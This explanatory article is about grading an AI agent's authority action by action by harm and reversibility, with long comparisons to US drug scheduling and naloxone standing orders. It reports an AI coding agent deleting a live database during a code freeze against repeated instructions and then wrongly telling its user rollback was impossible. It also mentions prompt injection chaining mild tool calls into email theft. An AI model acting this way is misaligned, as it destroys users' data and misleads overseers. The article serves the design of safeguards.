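# Grading AI agent authority by how reversible and harmful each action is

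## What does it mean to grade an agent's authority action by action?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment service. Grading its authority action by action means deciding, for each kind of action, whether the agent may go ahead alone, must ask a person first, or may not act at all. The grade depends mostly on how much harm the action would do if it were wrong, and on whether anyone could undo it. The alternative is to trust or distrust the agent as a whole.

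### A database deletion in July 2025

An incident involving an AI agent from the software company Replit illustrates most of the problem. The agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary English. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an app with it. By SaaStr's account, the agent then deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It did so during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the data. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, eleven times in capital letters.

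The deletion took one short command, `npm run db:push`, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which drew on Lemkin's screenshots. The command brings a database's structure into line with the app's code. In an explanation that 80 Level reproduced, the agent said it had panicked when the database appeared empty, and that the command had looked "safe" because Drizzle, the library that handles the database, had detected no changes. An agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what happened, because it is also generated text. But the part about Drizzle describes the recognisable mistake of treating a destructive action as harmless.

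The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reprinted, that it had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. In a statement that The Stack quoted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that the company kept backups with a one-click restore. Masad said the agent gave a false answer because it lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. An incident-monitor entry, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), lists the loss as permanent, but an AI system wrote that text, and both Lemkin and Replit contradict it. It is still unclear whether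 all the data came back, because SaaStr describes a successful recovery but does not give the number of records restored.

### Tool calls, authority and gates

The usual unit for grading is the tool call, a single request from an agent to a tool. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools, a call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `get_weather` and "New York" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A tool may also carry tool annotations, which are labels that describe its behaviour. The standard has four of these hints, which cover whether the tool only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that a tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four, and warned that an untrusted supplier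 can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway.

An agent's authority is what its operator permits it to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. In Lemkin's project, the agent had no authority to change anything during the freeze, but it was still connected to the live data because Replit then used one database for preview, testing and production. The freeze consisted only of written instructions to the agent. SaaStr concluded that it was impossible to enforce a true freeze on the platform as Replit had built it.

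The project lacked a gate, a check outside the agent that examines each tool call before it runs. A gate assigns each action to a tier, a class of actions that share one rule: go ahead, ask, or stop. A gate that placed `db:push` in a tier for changes to live data could have held the command back, whatever the agent had concluded about Drizzle. Replit chose a blunter remedy and took away the agent's ability to change live data by separating the development and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database. This keeps development work from endangering live data, but an agent whose job is to change live data still needs tiers.

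### Reversibility and severity are separate questions

When Lemkin asked the agent to score its own error, it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. It had also told him that the loss was permanent. The score is about severity, which is how much harm an action does if it is wrong, whether or not anyone can undo it. The claim of permanence is about reversibility. An action is reversible when someone with the means and the authority can fully restore the earlier state. Everyday office work includes examples of every combination of severity and reversibility.

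| | Someone can restore the earlier state | Nobody can restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Renaming a folder of photographs | Sending a colleague an email with a spelling mistake |
| **Great harm if wrong** | Deleting the payroll file on the eve of payday, with a complete backup at hand | Emailing a patient's medical record to a stranger |

A rule based only on severity would treat the payroll file and the medical record alike, even though a tested backup makes the payroll deletion largely tolerable and does nothing for the patient. Grading only by reversibility would put the misspelt email in the same category as the medical record. Whoever had to approve both would spend the day approving ordinary emails, and would probably read them less and less closely.

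Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give another reason to assess reversibility and harm separately. Some actions are compensable, meaning that they can't be exactly undone but someone can make up for them at a known and limited cost, as a shop does with a refund. Such an action may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. For example, if a mistaken charge causes a customer's rent payment to fail, a refund the following week doesn't solve that problem.

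Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The acting party must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of the old values meets the first condition but might meet neither of the others.

Lemkin's database met the requirement for a record, since a backup existed, and Lemkin was able to run the rollback. It is unclear how much outsiders had relied on the data, but probably few had, since heise online reported Lemkin as saying that the app was a demonstration with real data in it. The agent's answer about recovery was wrong, and the agent could have checked it if it had had the documents.

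These conditions depend on the setting as much as on the command. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each production database for seven days by default. Users can shorten that window or switch it off, and shared workspace members with read-only access cannot restore anything. Under the default setting, a deletion becomes irreversible after seven days if there is no other backup. In a similar but worse accident a year after Lemkin's, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

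### Grading the action, the agent or the model

Much of the writing on how far to trust agents grades the whole agent instead. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

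The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's skill. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a simple one that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised. The essay proposes that an outside body certify the maximum level for a given agent in a given environment. The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent's tools or environment changed, for example if it gained a tool that can manipulate a database.

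This helps a buyer estimate how much attention an agent will need, but it doesn't settle the harder question of which actions need approval. A level 4 agent seeks approval for consequential actions, and the essay lists as an open question how the agent can reliably identify them. Tiers classify actions in advance, so the agent doesn't have to decide. Assigning a level also doesn't enforce it. Lemkin's written instructions required the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission, which is level 4 at most on the essay's scale, but the agent ran the command anyway.

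Developers also grade the underlying model by its capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as the essay describes them, set risk thresholds partly by whether a model can complete certain long tasks, such as AI research, by itself. Those thresholds address what a model could do in the worst case. Nothing in Lemkin's project would have crossed them, because typing `npm run db:push` takes no unusual skill. The essay adds that the line between levels can mislead here too, because an agent that needs only one easy approval to complete a dangerous task is nearly as risky as one that needs none.

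The strongest reason to grade each action separately is that one task usually mixes actions that differ in how reversible and harmful they are. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer list and write to the people affected. The agent must read the list, which changes nothing. It may try out the merge on a private copy, which it can throw away. Then it deletes rows from the live list, and whether that is safe to leave to the agent depends on saving the rows first, which is called prior-state capture. The letters cannot be recalled once sent, so a person might reasonably want to read them first. If the agent finds that it lacks access to some of the records, it should have no way of granting itself more. A single level of authority for the whole task would either require a person to approve every read or let the letters go out unchecked.

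Ordinary programming tools vary just as much. Waghmare and Sufi tested six of them, three for Git, the system with which programmers track versions of their code, and three for SQLite, a small database. On the pair's five-class scale, one of several published scales for sorting actions, the six tools cover every class:

- viewing pending changes or running a read-only query has no effect;
- saving a version of the code is restorable;
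- creating a table is compensable;
- clearing the list of changes marked for the next version is hard to recover from;
- writing to the database is irreversible.

A tool's label is a starting point for its tier, and circumstances can move the tier up or down. The tests supported some labels better than others. The documented way of undoing a saved version failed to restore the markers of a half-finished merge. A database write, however, could be reversed when the researchers had captured the old values and nobody had since changed the same row.

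Grading actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Searching a mailbox is harmless by itself, but much less so when the same agent has also read a web page with an attacker's instructions hidden in it and has a tool for sending messages. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol conclude that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, and that no label on one tool can capture this. A gate that checks each call in isolation would allow every step of an email theft if each step looked mild enough.

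### Earlier forms of the idea

The oldest version of this idea is the principle of least privilege in computer security, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from both errors and break-ins, and it would have kept a development agent away from a production database. But in its usual form, the principle sets access once for the whole job. If one step involves deleting rows, the program can delete rows throughout the job. Tiers add a middle option, where the agent has access to a tool but must ask before using it.

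The idea of considering reversibility came from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Waghmare and Sufi name two forerunners in that field. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot-like agent to do a task and, at the same time, to return to the start. Training it to return also produced an estimate of how likely it was to get back from any given position. When the estimate fell too low, the agent stopped the attempt before it got stuck.

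Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in work that they revised in 2019, penalised side effects through what they called relative reachability. Their penalty compares the agent's actual situation *x* with a baseline *b*, the situation that would have followed had the agent done nothing at that step:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, R(*b*, *s*) − R(*x*, *s*))

Here R(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. An agent that pushes a box into a corner and cannot pull it out can no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, and it receives a penalty for each of those states. The baseline matters because a cruder penalty that compares everything with the starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent irreversible events it should not interfere with, such as a person eating lunch.

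In both methods the agent learns restraint, so the restraint is only as good as the training. The penalty also requires measuring reachability across states, which is feasible in a small simulated world but far harder in a company's email system. Present-day gates use the same test of whether an action can be undone, but they rely on rules outside the agent, as least privilege does.

Medicine is a useful comparison because it has long tied authority to specific acts. The law sorts controlled drugs into schedules with different prescribing rules, and standing orders let staff give certain treatments without asking a prescriber each time. Medicine also has decades of experience using such rules, while agent software has only a few years.

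## What do drug schedules grade, and what do they require?

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs that people misuse into five legal classes called schedules, from Schedule I, the strictest, to Schedule V, the loosest. A drug's schedule determines who may prescribe it, what form the prescription must take and how often a pharmacist may refill it. The schedules grade a drug's potential for abuse, so insulin is on no schedule even though one wrong dose can kill a patient. This limits their use as ready-made tiers for AI agents, since the usual worry about an AI system is that it will make a mistake.

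### How a drug gets its schedule

Officials must normally make specific findings before they place a drug in a schedule, under the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2023). The findings differ by schedule:

- **Schedule I:** a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Heroin and LSD are here.
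- **Schedule II:** a high potential for abuse and an accepted medical use, with abuse liable to cause severe dependence. Examples are morphine, fentanyl and amphetamine.
- **Schedule III:** less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II, an accepted medical use, and a risk of moderate or low physical dependence or high psychological dependence. Ketamine and anabolic steroids qualify.
- **Schedule IV:** a low potential for abuse compared with Schedule III, an accepted medical use, and limited dependence. Diazepam and tramadol are examples.
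- **Schedule V:** a low potential for abuse compared with Schedule IV, an accepted medical use, and still more limited dependence. This covers pregabalin and some cough medicines with codeine.

Schedules III through V are each defined by comparison with other schedules, so officials have to place a new drug by its resemblance to drugs they have already placed. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, points out that the Act also does not define the terms at the top of the scale, "high potential for abuse" and "currently accepted medical use", and that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has long interpreted them strictly.

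Schedule I also combines abuse potential, which is a property of the drug, with accepted medical use, which depends partly on whether anyone has run the trials. The DEA has taken the view that an abused drug with no accepted medical use belongs in Schedule I, even if it is less dangerous than drugs in Schedule II. A drug can therefore be in the strictest class because it lacks evidence of medical use. The Model Context Protocol similarly treats an unlabelled tool as the worst case, although a developer can label a tool in minutes and a clinical trial takes years.

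Before making the findings, officials consider eight factors:

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse;
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect;
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it;
4. its history and current pattern of abuse;
5. the scope, duration and significance of that abuse;
6. the risk to public health;
7. its liability to cause psychological or physical dependence;
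8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control.

The Act assigns no weights to its eight factors. The sixth factor is broad enough to cover accidental overdoses, but none is specifically about errors in prescribing or giving the drug.

The DEA, the Department of Health and Human Services or an outside petitioner can start the scheduling process. The Attorney General formally holds the power to schedule drugs but usually delegates it to the DEA. The DEA collects data and asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. According to a March scheduling rule in the Federal Register (2026), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prepares this evaluation with the agreement of the National Institute on Drug Abuse. The health department then recommends either a schedule or no control. If it recommends no control, the DEA may not control the drug. Otherwise,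 the DEA publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, holds a hearing if an affected party asks for one, and issues a final rule.

The health department and the DEA recently disagreed over how far the department's recommendations bind the DEA. The dispute concerned the department's 2023 recommendation to move marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. According to The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?*, the department held that its recommendations bound the DEA throughout the process. The DEA argued that they bound it only until it published a proposed rule, after which it could consider other evidence. In 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal disputes between agencies, agreed with the DEA. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) describes the opinion as making a recommendation binding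 until formal rulemaking opens and requiring the DEA to give it "significant deference" from then on. The Regulatory Review oversimplifies the opinion by reporting that it found the recommendations not binding.

The government can schedule some drugs without most of this procedure. Congress can do so by passing a law, without making any findings, as it did when it put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. The Attorney General can also skip the findings and the usual procedures when a drug treaty requires control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*. The DEA can temporarily put a substance in Schedule I to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, for two years with a possible third.

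### What each schedule requires

The table gives the main federal rules. States can add stricter ones, and many do.

| | Schedule I | Schedule II | Schedules III and IV | Schedule V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may prescribe** | Nobody; registered researchers may use the drug in approved studies | Practitioners with a DEA registration and authority from their state | As for Schedule II, though some states let more professions prescribe | As for III and IV; pharmacists may sell a few products without a prescription where state law allows |
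| **Form of prescription** | None | Written or electronic; oral only in an emergency | Written, electronic or oral | Written, electronic or oral |
| **Refills** | None | None | Up to five, within six months of the date of issue | As the prescriber authorises |
| **Records** | Special order form for each purchase; separate files | Special order form for each purchase; separate files | Ordinary invoices; files that staff can readily retrieve | As for III and IV |
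| **Storage at manufacturers and wholesalers** | Safe or vault | Safe or vault | Locked cage or similar secure area | As for III and IV |
| **Storage at pharmacies and clinics** | Locked cabinet | Locked cabinet; a pharmacy may instead scatter the drug among its other stock to hinder thieves | As for Schedule II | As for Schedule II |

The largest practical change for patients is between Schedules II and III, because Schedule III drugs can be refilled and prescribed by telephone. Schedule II drugs cannot be refilled, but a prescriber who sees a legitimate need can write several prescriptions on one day, covering up to 90 days in total, with the earliest filling date on each later one. StatPearls, a clinical reference series, explains that this helps patients who would have difficulty making a monthly visit.

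Drug schedules apply to products as well as substances. Codeine alone is in Schedule II, tablets that combine a limited amount of it with paracetamol are in Schedule III, and some weak codeine cough syrups are in Schedule V. The law controls these mixtures less strictly because codeine is harder to abuse when diluted. Similarly, the same command in an agent's tool may delete one test record or a customer database, depending only on its arguments.

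Every prescriber of controlled drugs needs a DEA registration, and the registration number contains an arithmetic check. The pharmacist adds the first, third and fifth digits, then adds twice the sum of the second, fourth and sixth. The last digit of the total must equal the seventh digit of the registration number. For 1234563, the sums are 9 and 24, which make 33, so the seventh digit, 3, is correct. This catches typing errors and careless forgeries, but anyone who knows the formula can make up a number that passes.

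### The emergency exception

A pharmacist normally needs a signed prescription to dispense a Schedule II drug. The prescriber may phone in the prescription instead if the patient needs the drug immediately, no suitable alternative exists, and the prescriber can't reasonably provide a written prescription in time.

The pharmacist is then responsible for several safeguards. According to the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Emergency Dispensing of Schedule II Medications* (2017), the pharmacist may supply only enough for the emergency period and must write the order down at once. A pharmacist who doesn't know the caller must make a reasonable effort to confirm that the order came from a registered practitioner. The federal rule suggests calling back on the number in the telephone directory, which is safer than using one the caller supplies. The prescriber then has seven days to deliver a signed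 prescription. If it doesn't arrive, the pharmacist must report this to the DEA or lose the legal protection for having dispensed the drug. Connecticut allows only 72 hours for the paperwork, according to the State of Connecticut's *Are oral prescriptions for controlled substances still permitted for Schedule II medications?*.

The signed prescription leaves a record with a name on it, though it can't undo a dose the patient has already swallowed. The reporting duty gives a second person a strong reason to pursue that record. An emergency override for an AI agent could copy this arrangement fairly directly, with a small permitted quantity, a check on who is asking, and a deadline that someone other than the requester must enforce.

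### Identity checks and monitoring databases

The DEA's 2010 rules for electronic prescribing replace the handwritten signature with a sequence of identity checks. First, an approved outside service or a hospital's credentialing office confirms the practitioner's identity. Two people must then act together to give the practitioner signing rights in the prescribing software, so that one dishonest administrator can't invent a prescriber. To sign, the practitioner must present two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a token separate from the computer; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint.

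Staff may type the prescription in advance, but they may not complete the signing step, and practitioners may not lend their tokens or passwords. According to a set of DEA training slides, the signing of a prescription "can not be delegated". These controls are good evidence of who approved a prescription but weaker evidence that the person read it, because a doctor who is too tired to read carefully can still present a fingerprint.

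A patient who visits five doctors may get five prescriptions that each look reasonable but are risky together. To catch this, pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense to a state monitoring database, usually within a day, and prescribers check the patient's history there before prescribing more. Missouri was the last state to open a statewide database, in 2023. Most of these databases cover only controlled drugs, though Nebraska's includes all dispensed prescriptions.

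The databases seem to work only when prescribers have to check them. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey, 2018) compared states that required prescribers to check the database with states that merely had one. Signs of opioid misuse, such as patients obtaining drugs from many doctors, fell where checking was compulsory, but the study found no effect in the other states. A log that covers all of an agent's sessions would have the same weakness if no gate checked it before the next action.

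### The harm of a mistaken dose

The harm in the Act's findings is mostly the harm of abuse and dependence. No schedule requires a finding about what happens if a nurse gives ten times the intended amount or a pharmacist picks up the wrong bottle. StatPearls describes the schedules as grading accepted medical use, abuse potential and "harmfulness", a common summary that can mislead readers about which harms are graded.

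The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit that studies medication errors, grades drugs by the harm they can cause when someone uses them in error. The drugs it lists as high-alert medications carry a heightened risk of significant harm. The institute stresses that mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others. It draws on error reports, published cases, practitioner surveys and expert review, and keeps separate lists for hospitals, long-term care and community pharmacies.

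Several of the most dangerous entries are on no schedule:

- **Insulin:** an overdose can lower blood sugar enough to cause seizures, coma or death.
- **Warfarin:** this anticoagulant has a narrow range between too little, which allows clots, and too much, which causes bleeding.
- **Concentrated potassium chloride:** staff must dilute it, and an undiluted injection can stop the heart.
- **Methotrexate for arthritis:** patients take it once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal.
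- **Neuromuscular blockers:** these paralyse the muscles, including those that a patient needs to breathe.

The two systems overlap. Opioids are on the high-alert list, and most are also controlled. Midazolam, a sedative that hospitals give by injection, is both high-alert and controlled. Testosterone is in Schedule III because athletes and others abuse it, but it is not a high-alert drug.

A 2017 death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows that an unscheduled drug can be more dangerous than a scheduled one. A nurse meant to give a patient midazolam, a Schedule IV sedative, before a scan. The nurse typed the first letters of its brand name into an automated drug cabinet, used an override, and took out vecuronium, an unscheduled neuromuscular blocker, instead. The patient stopped breathing and later died. A gate based on the schedules would have treated midazolam as riskier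 than vecuronium.

Hospital admissions show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Emergency Hospitalizations for Adverse Drug Events in Older Americans* (Budnitz et al., 2011) used surveillance data from 58 US hospitals for 2007 to 2009. It estimated that adverse drug events put nearly 100,000 people aged 65 or over in hospital each year, and that about two-thirds of those admissions involved unintentional overdoses. Warfarin was involved in 33% of the admissions, insulin in 14%, antiplatelet drugs in 13% and diabetes tablets in 11%. None of these is a controlled drug. The exact shares are out of date, since many patients now take newer anticoagulants instead of warfarin, and they also reflect how many people took each drug. Still, they suggest that the schedules are a poor guide to where errors do damage. A rule that bars an AI system from prescribing controlled drugs, as Utah's did, doesn't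 cover warfarin or insulin, so any limits on those have to come from another rule.

The high-alert list is advice without the force of law, and each hospital decides which drugs to include and what precautions to take. The usual ones are restricted storage, standard concentrations, warning labels, dose limits in infusion pumps and, for selected tasks, an independent check by a second person. The list also contains little information about reversibility. Insulin gets the same designation as drugs that can cause a brain bleed, although glucose can correct an insulin overdose if somebody notices in time and no antidote restores brain tissue lost to a bleed. Anyone grading an agent's actions can use the list as a rough model for severity but will have to develop the grades for reversibility separately.

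### What happened when hydrocodone moved to Schedule II

Moving a drug between schedules changes what prescribers do. The best-known case is the opioid hydrocodone. Hydrocodone alone was in Schedule II, but the popular tablets that combined it with paracetamol were in Schedule III, so patients could get five refills. On 6 October 2014 the DEA moved the combinations to Schedule II, which ended refills and routine telephone prescriptions.

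Christopher Jones, Peter Lurie and Douglas Throckmorton (2016), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared national dispensing in the twelve months before the change with the twelve months after it. Prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations fell by 22%, or about 26 million, and tablets fell by 16%, or about 1.1 billion. Most of the drop in prescriptions came from the loss of refills. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by about 5%, and tablets by about 1%, so substitution offset only a small part of the reduction.

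A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, because US opioid prescribing had been falling since about 2012. Tramadol, an obvious substitute, also became a controlled drug that August, which may have limited substitution. But a fall this large and sudden, concentrated in the refills the rule banned, is hard to attribute to the general trend.

Prescribers may have adapted by writing larger prescriptions. Prescriptions fell by 22% but tablets by only 16%, which implies that the average prescription grew by about 8%. Joceline Habbouche and colleagues (2018) measured this increase directly among nearly 22,000 surgical patients in Michigan, in *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change With Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery*. After the change, the first prescription grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. Refills fell, and the total amount patients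 obtained in the 30 days after surgery did not change significantly. Surgeons apparently prescribed more at the start because they could no longer authorise refills by telephone.

Some demand may have moved to illegal markets. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids on buying through online illicit marketplaces* (James Martin and colleagues, 2018) tracked sales on hidden online drug markets. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US vendors, compared with the 6.7% the study's model predicted without the new schedule. Sales of prescription sedatives, stimulants and steroids showed no comparable change, which strengthens the link between the new schedule and the higher opioid share. However, the study measured only shares of an illegal market, so it can't show how many buyers were former patients.

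The Michigan result is probably the most useful for tiers in general. A stricter rule led people to make fewer requests and put more into each one. If an operator requires approval for every database change, an agent might likewise submit fewer, larger changes, each harder to review.

### Slow to act and slow to let go

Critics of drug scheduling have plenty of evidence that it is slow. In 1999 the DEA received a petition to tighten control of hydrocodone combinations, and it took fifteen years to do so. More recently, the FDA took three years to answer the DEA's request for an evaluation of xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl, according to a Bureaucracy Times summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The DEA had not finished its own review by spring 2026.

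One defense of slow drug scheduling is that the scientific review is what takes the time. When Congress considered scheduling xylazine by statute, the R Street Institute's *Drug Scheduling Decisions Must Follow the Science* urged senators to respect the health department's eight-factor evaluation. Emergency scheduling also gives the DEA a faster route for some new street drugs, but temporary restrictions tend to last. In February 2018 the DEA placed a class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I for two years, and Congress had extended the order ten times by June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Congress made the control permanent the following month.

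Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that the system also leans towards restriction, because law enforcement officials have taken over decisions that Congress reserved for health experts. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, part of his case is that the DEA puts drugs in highly restrictive schedules more often than it loosens or removes controls. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many newly scheduled drugs are synthetic street drugs with no medical use, and a neutral agency would restrict most of those too.

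His account of MDMA is more persuasive. When the DEA sought to put it in Schedule I, the health department "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions. Research on the drug then stalled for 20 years because such studies were expensive and heavily regulated. A strict classification therefore partly sustains itself, because a drug needs evidence of medical use to leave Schedule I, and being in Schedule I makes that evidence hard to produce.

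Officials have, however, sometimes declined to schedule a drug or loosened the controls on one. In 2018 the health department blocked the scheduling of kratom, a plant that some people use in place of opioids, because it thought a ban could push users towards heroin and increase fatal overdoses. The DEA moved dronabinol capsules, which contain a synthetic form of the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, from Schedule II to Schedule III in 1999, and it removed the constipation drug naloxegol from the schedules entirely in 2015. Both medicines had a manufacturer with an approved product and a commercial reason to supply the data, whereas an unpatented plant has no such manufacturer.

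The GAO report, published in September 2026, found that from 2020 to 2025 the DEA requested and considered the health department's evaluation for all 95 substances where the law required one. The DEA's decision matched the department's recommendation in all 84 cases with a final rule. This is evidence against the idea that the DEA routinely overrides the scientists, but it is not conclusive, because the MDMA case shows that the agencies can also agree when the health department follows the DEA.

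The auditors were more troubled by how little the agencies had written down. The DEA had no policies or procedures for how its staff evaluate or schedule substances, according to The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026). The site opposes rescheduling marijuana, but the article quotes the audit at length. The FDA had never defined "potential for abuse" and relied on "professional judgment". Its officials said the lack of a definition causes difficulty when a substance, such as xylazine, doesn't resemble anything already on the schedules. The agencies responded that their staff are qualified scientists and that each evaluation is too individual for a fixed procedure. That is a fair point about unusual drugs, but without a fixed procedure, outsiders can't easily check whether two similar drugs were treated the same way. All the agencies accepted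 the GAO's recommendations.

Marijuana illustrates most of these problems. Campaigners first petitioned to move it out of Schedule I in 1972. The health department's 2023 recommendation used a new two-part test for accepted medical use instead of the older five-part test, which followed FDA's drug-approval standards. According to The Drug Report, an FDA official acknowledged at a June 2026 hearing that marijuana would have failed the older test. Supporters of the new test can answer that the old one treated accepted medical use as nearly the same thing as FDA approval, though the Act doesn't define it that way. Either way, the proposed change of schedule results largely from a change in the test.

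In April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana products that are FDA-approved or covered by a state medical marijuana licence to Schedule III with immediate effect (Justice Department, 2026). Other marijuana remains in Schedule I while a separate proceeding considers it. The judge in that proceeding paused it on 29 September at the request of three opponents, who wanted to use the GAO report, according to Hasse's *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026). The report makes no finding about cannabis. In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing but allowed further briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, a group that campaigns for reform. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported that the parties had filed their final briefs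 by 6 November and that the judge had yet to issue a recommendation.

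## How do standing orders let staff act without asking a prescriber each time?

A drug's schedule limits how it may be prescribed, but a prescriber must still decide on each prescription. A standing order removes that step by giving others a prescriber's written authorisation, in advance, to provide a treatment when stated conditions are met. For example, a nurse at a flu clinic can vaccinate a hundred people without phoning a doctor about any of them. The prescriber has already decided which types of patient should get the vaccine, and the nurse judges whether each person qualifies.

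The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Standing Delegation Order Policy Term Definition* requires a standing order to describe a patient population, set out the circumstances for acting, and limit the authority it delegates. A workable order must also specify the dose, when staff should stop and call someone, what they must record, and who is responsible for the decision.

### A naloxone order, line by line

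Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by displacing the opioid from receptors in the brain. In *Statewide Naloxone Standing Order for Nurses* (2023), Jasmine Zapata, a physician and a chief medical officer in Wisconsin's health department, authorised nurses across the state to hand out naloxone and to give it in emergencies.

| Part of the order | What it provides |
|---|---|
| **Who may act** | Registered and practical nurses with a Wisconsin licence who have completed the training and work outside traditional health care settings, for example in schools |
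| **On whom** | Anyone in a public health or school setting who becomes unresponsive, loses consciousness, is not breathing or has no pulse |
| **What to check** | Whether the person responds to speech and touch, and whether there is a pulse |
| **Whom to exclude** | People with a known allergy or hypersensitivity to naloxone |
| **Dose** | One 4 mg nasal spray, or 0.4 mg injected into the upper arm or thigh, or 2 mg from a syringe with a nasal attachment, half in each nostril |
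| **When to repeat** | After three minutes without a response, or if the person relapses |
| **Whom to call** | Emergency services, immediately; the nurse stays until the crew takes over |
| **What to record** | Vital signs, treatments, the times of the event and the dose, the staff involved, and the person's response |
| **Who signs** | Zapata; every site keeps a signed copy on file |
| **When it ends** | When Zapata, the head of the department or someone acting for either withdraws it |

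The conditions for giving naloxone spray cover much more than opioid overdoses. A student who collapses from low blood sugar would meet them, and a nurse could give the spray without breaking the order. This is sensible because the order is based on the premise that naloxone does no harm to someone who isn't having an opioid overdose. The conditions can therefore be signs a nurse can see or feel within seconds. An order for a more dangerous drug would have to require something closer to a diagnosis.

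The nurse calls for help at the start but doesn't need permission to give naloxone. The call brings in people who can do more, which matters because naloxone can wear off after 30 to 90 minutes while the opioid is still in the body. The order sets no maximum number of doses, although the kits it describes hold two. Its precaution about pregnancy requires the hardest judgement. A pregnant woman who is dependent on opioids should get naloxone only in a life-threatening overdose, because it can cause withdrawal in the fetus.

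Most states have something similar. According to Network for Public Health Law's *Characteristics of Statewide Naloxone Distribution Mechanisms Update* (2024), a few use a licensing board's protocol or an agreement with pharmacists in place of a standing order. The states differ more over how long the permission lasts and who has to report on its use:

- Virginia has a closed list of people who may dispense the drug, which includes firefighters, school nurses and trained resident assistants in student housing. Virginia Department of Health's *Statewide Standing Order for Naloxone and Other Opioid Reversal Agents* (2026) runs for two years but lapses early if the health commissioner resigns, retires or loses the post.
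- In Indiana, organisations must register every year and report how much they dispensed, under Indiana Department of Health's *Statewide Standing Order For Overdose Intervention Drugs* (2025).
- Wisconsin has a separate order for pharmacists. Zapata (2025), in *Statewide Naloxone Standing Order for Pharmacists*, requires an hour's training and quarterly reports, and tells pharmacists to refer anyone with a contraindication to a medical provider.

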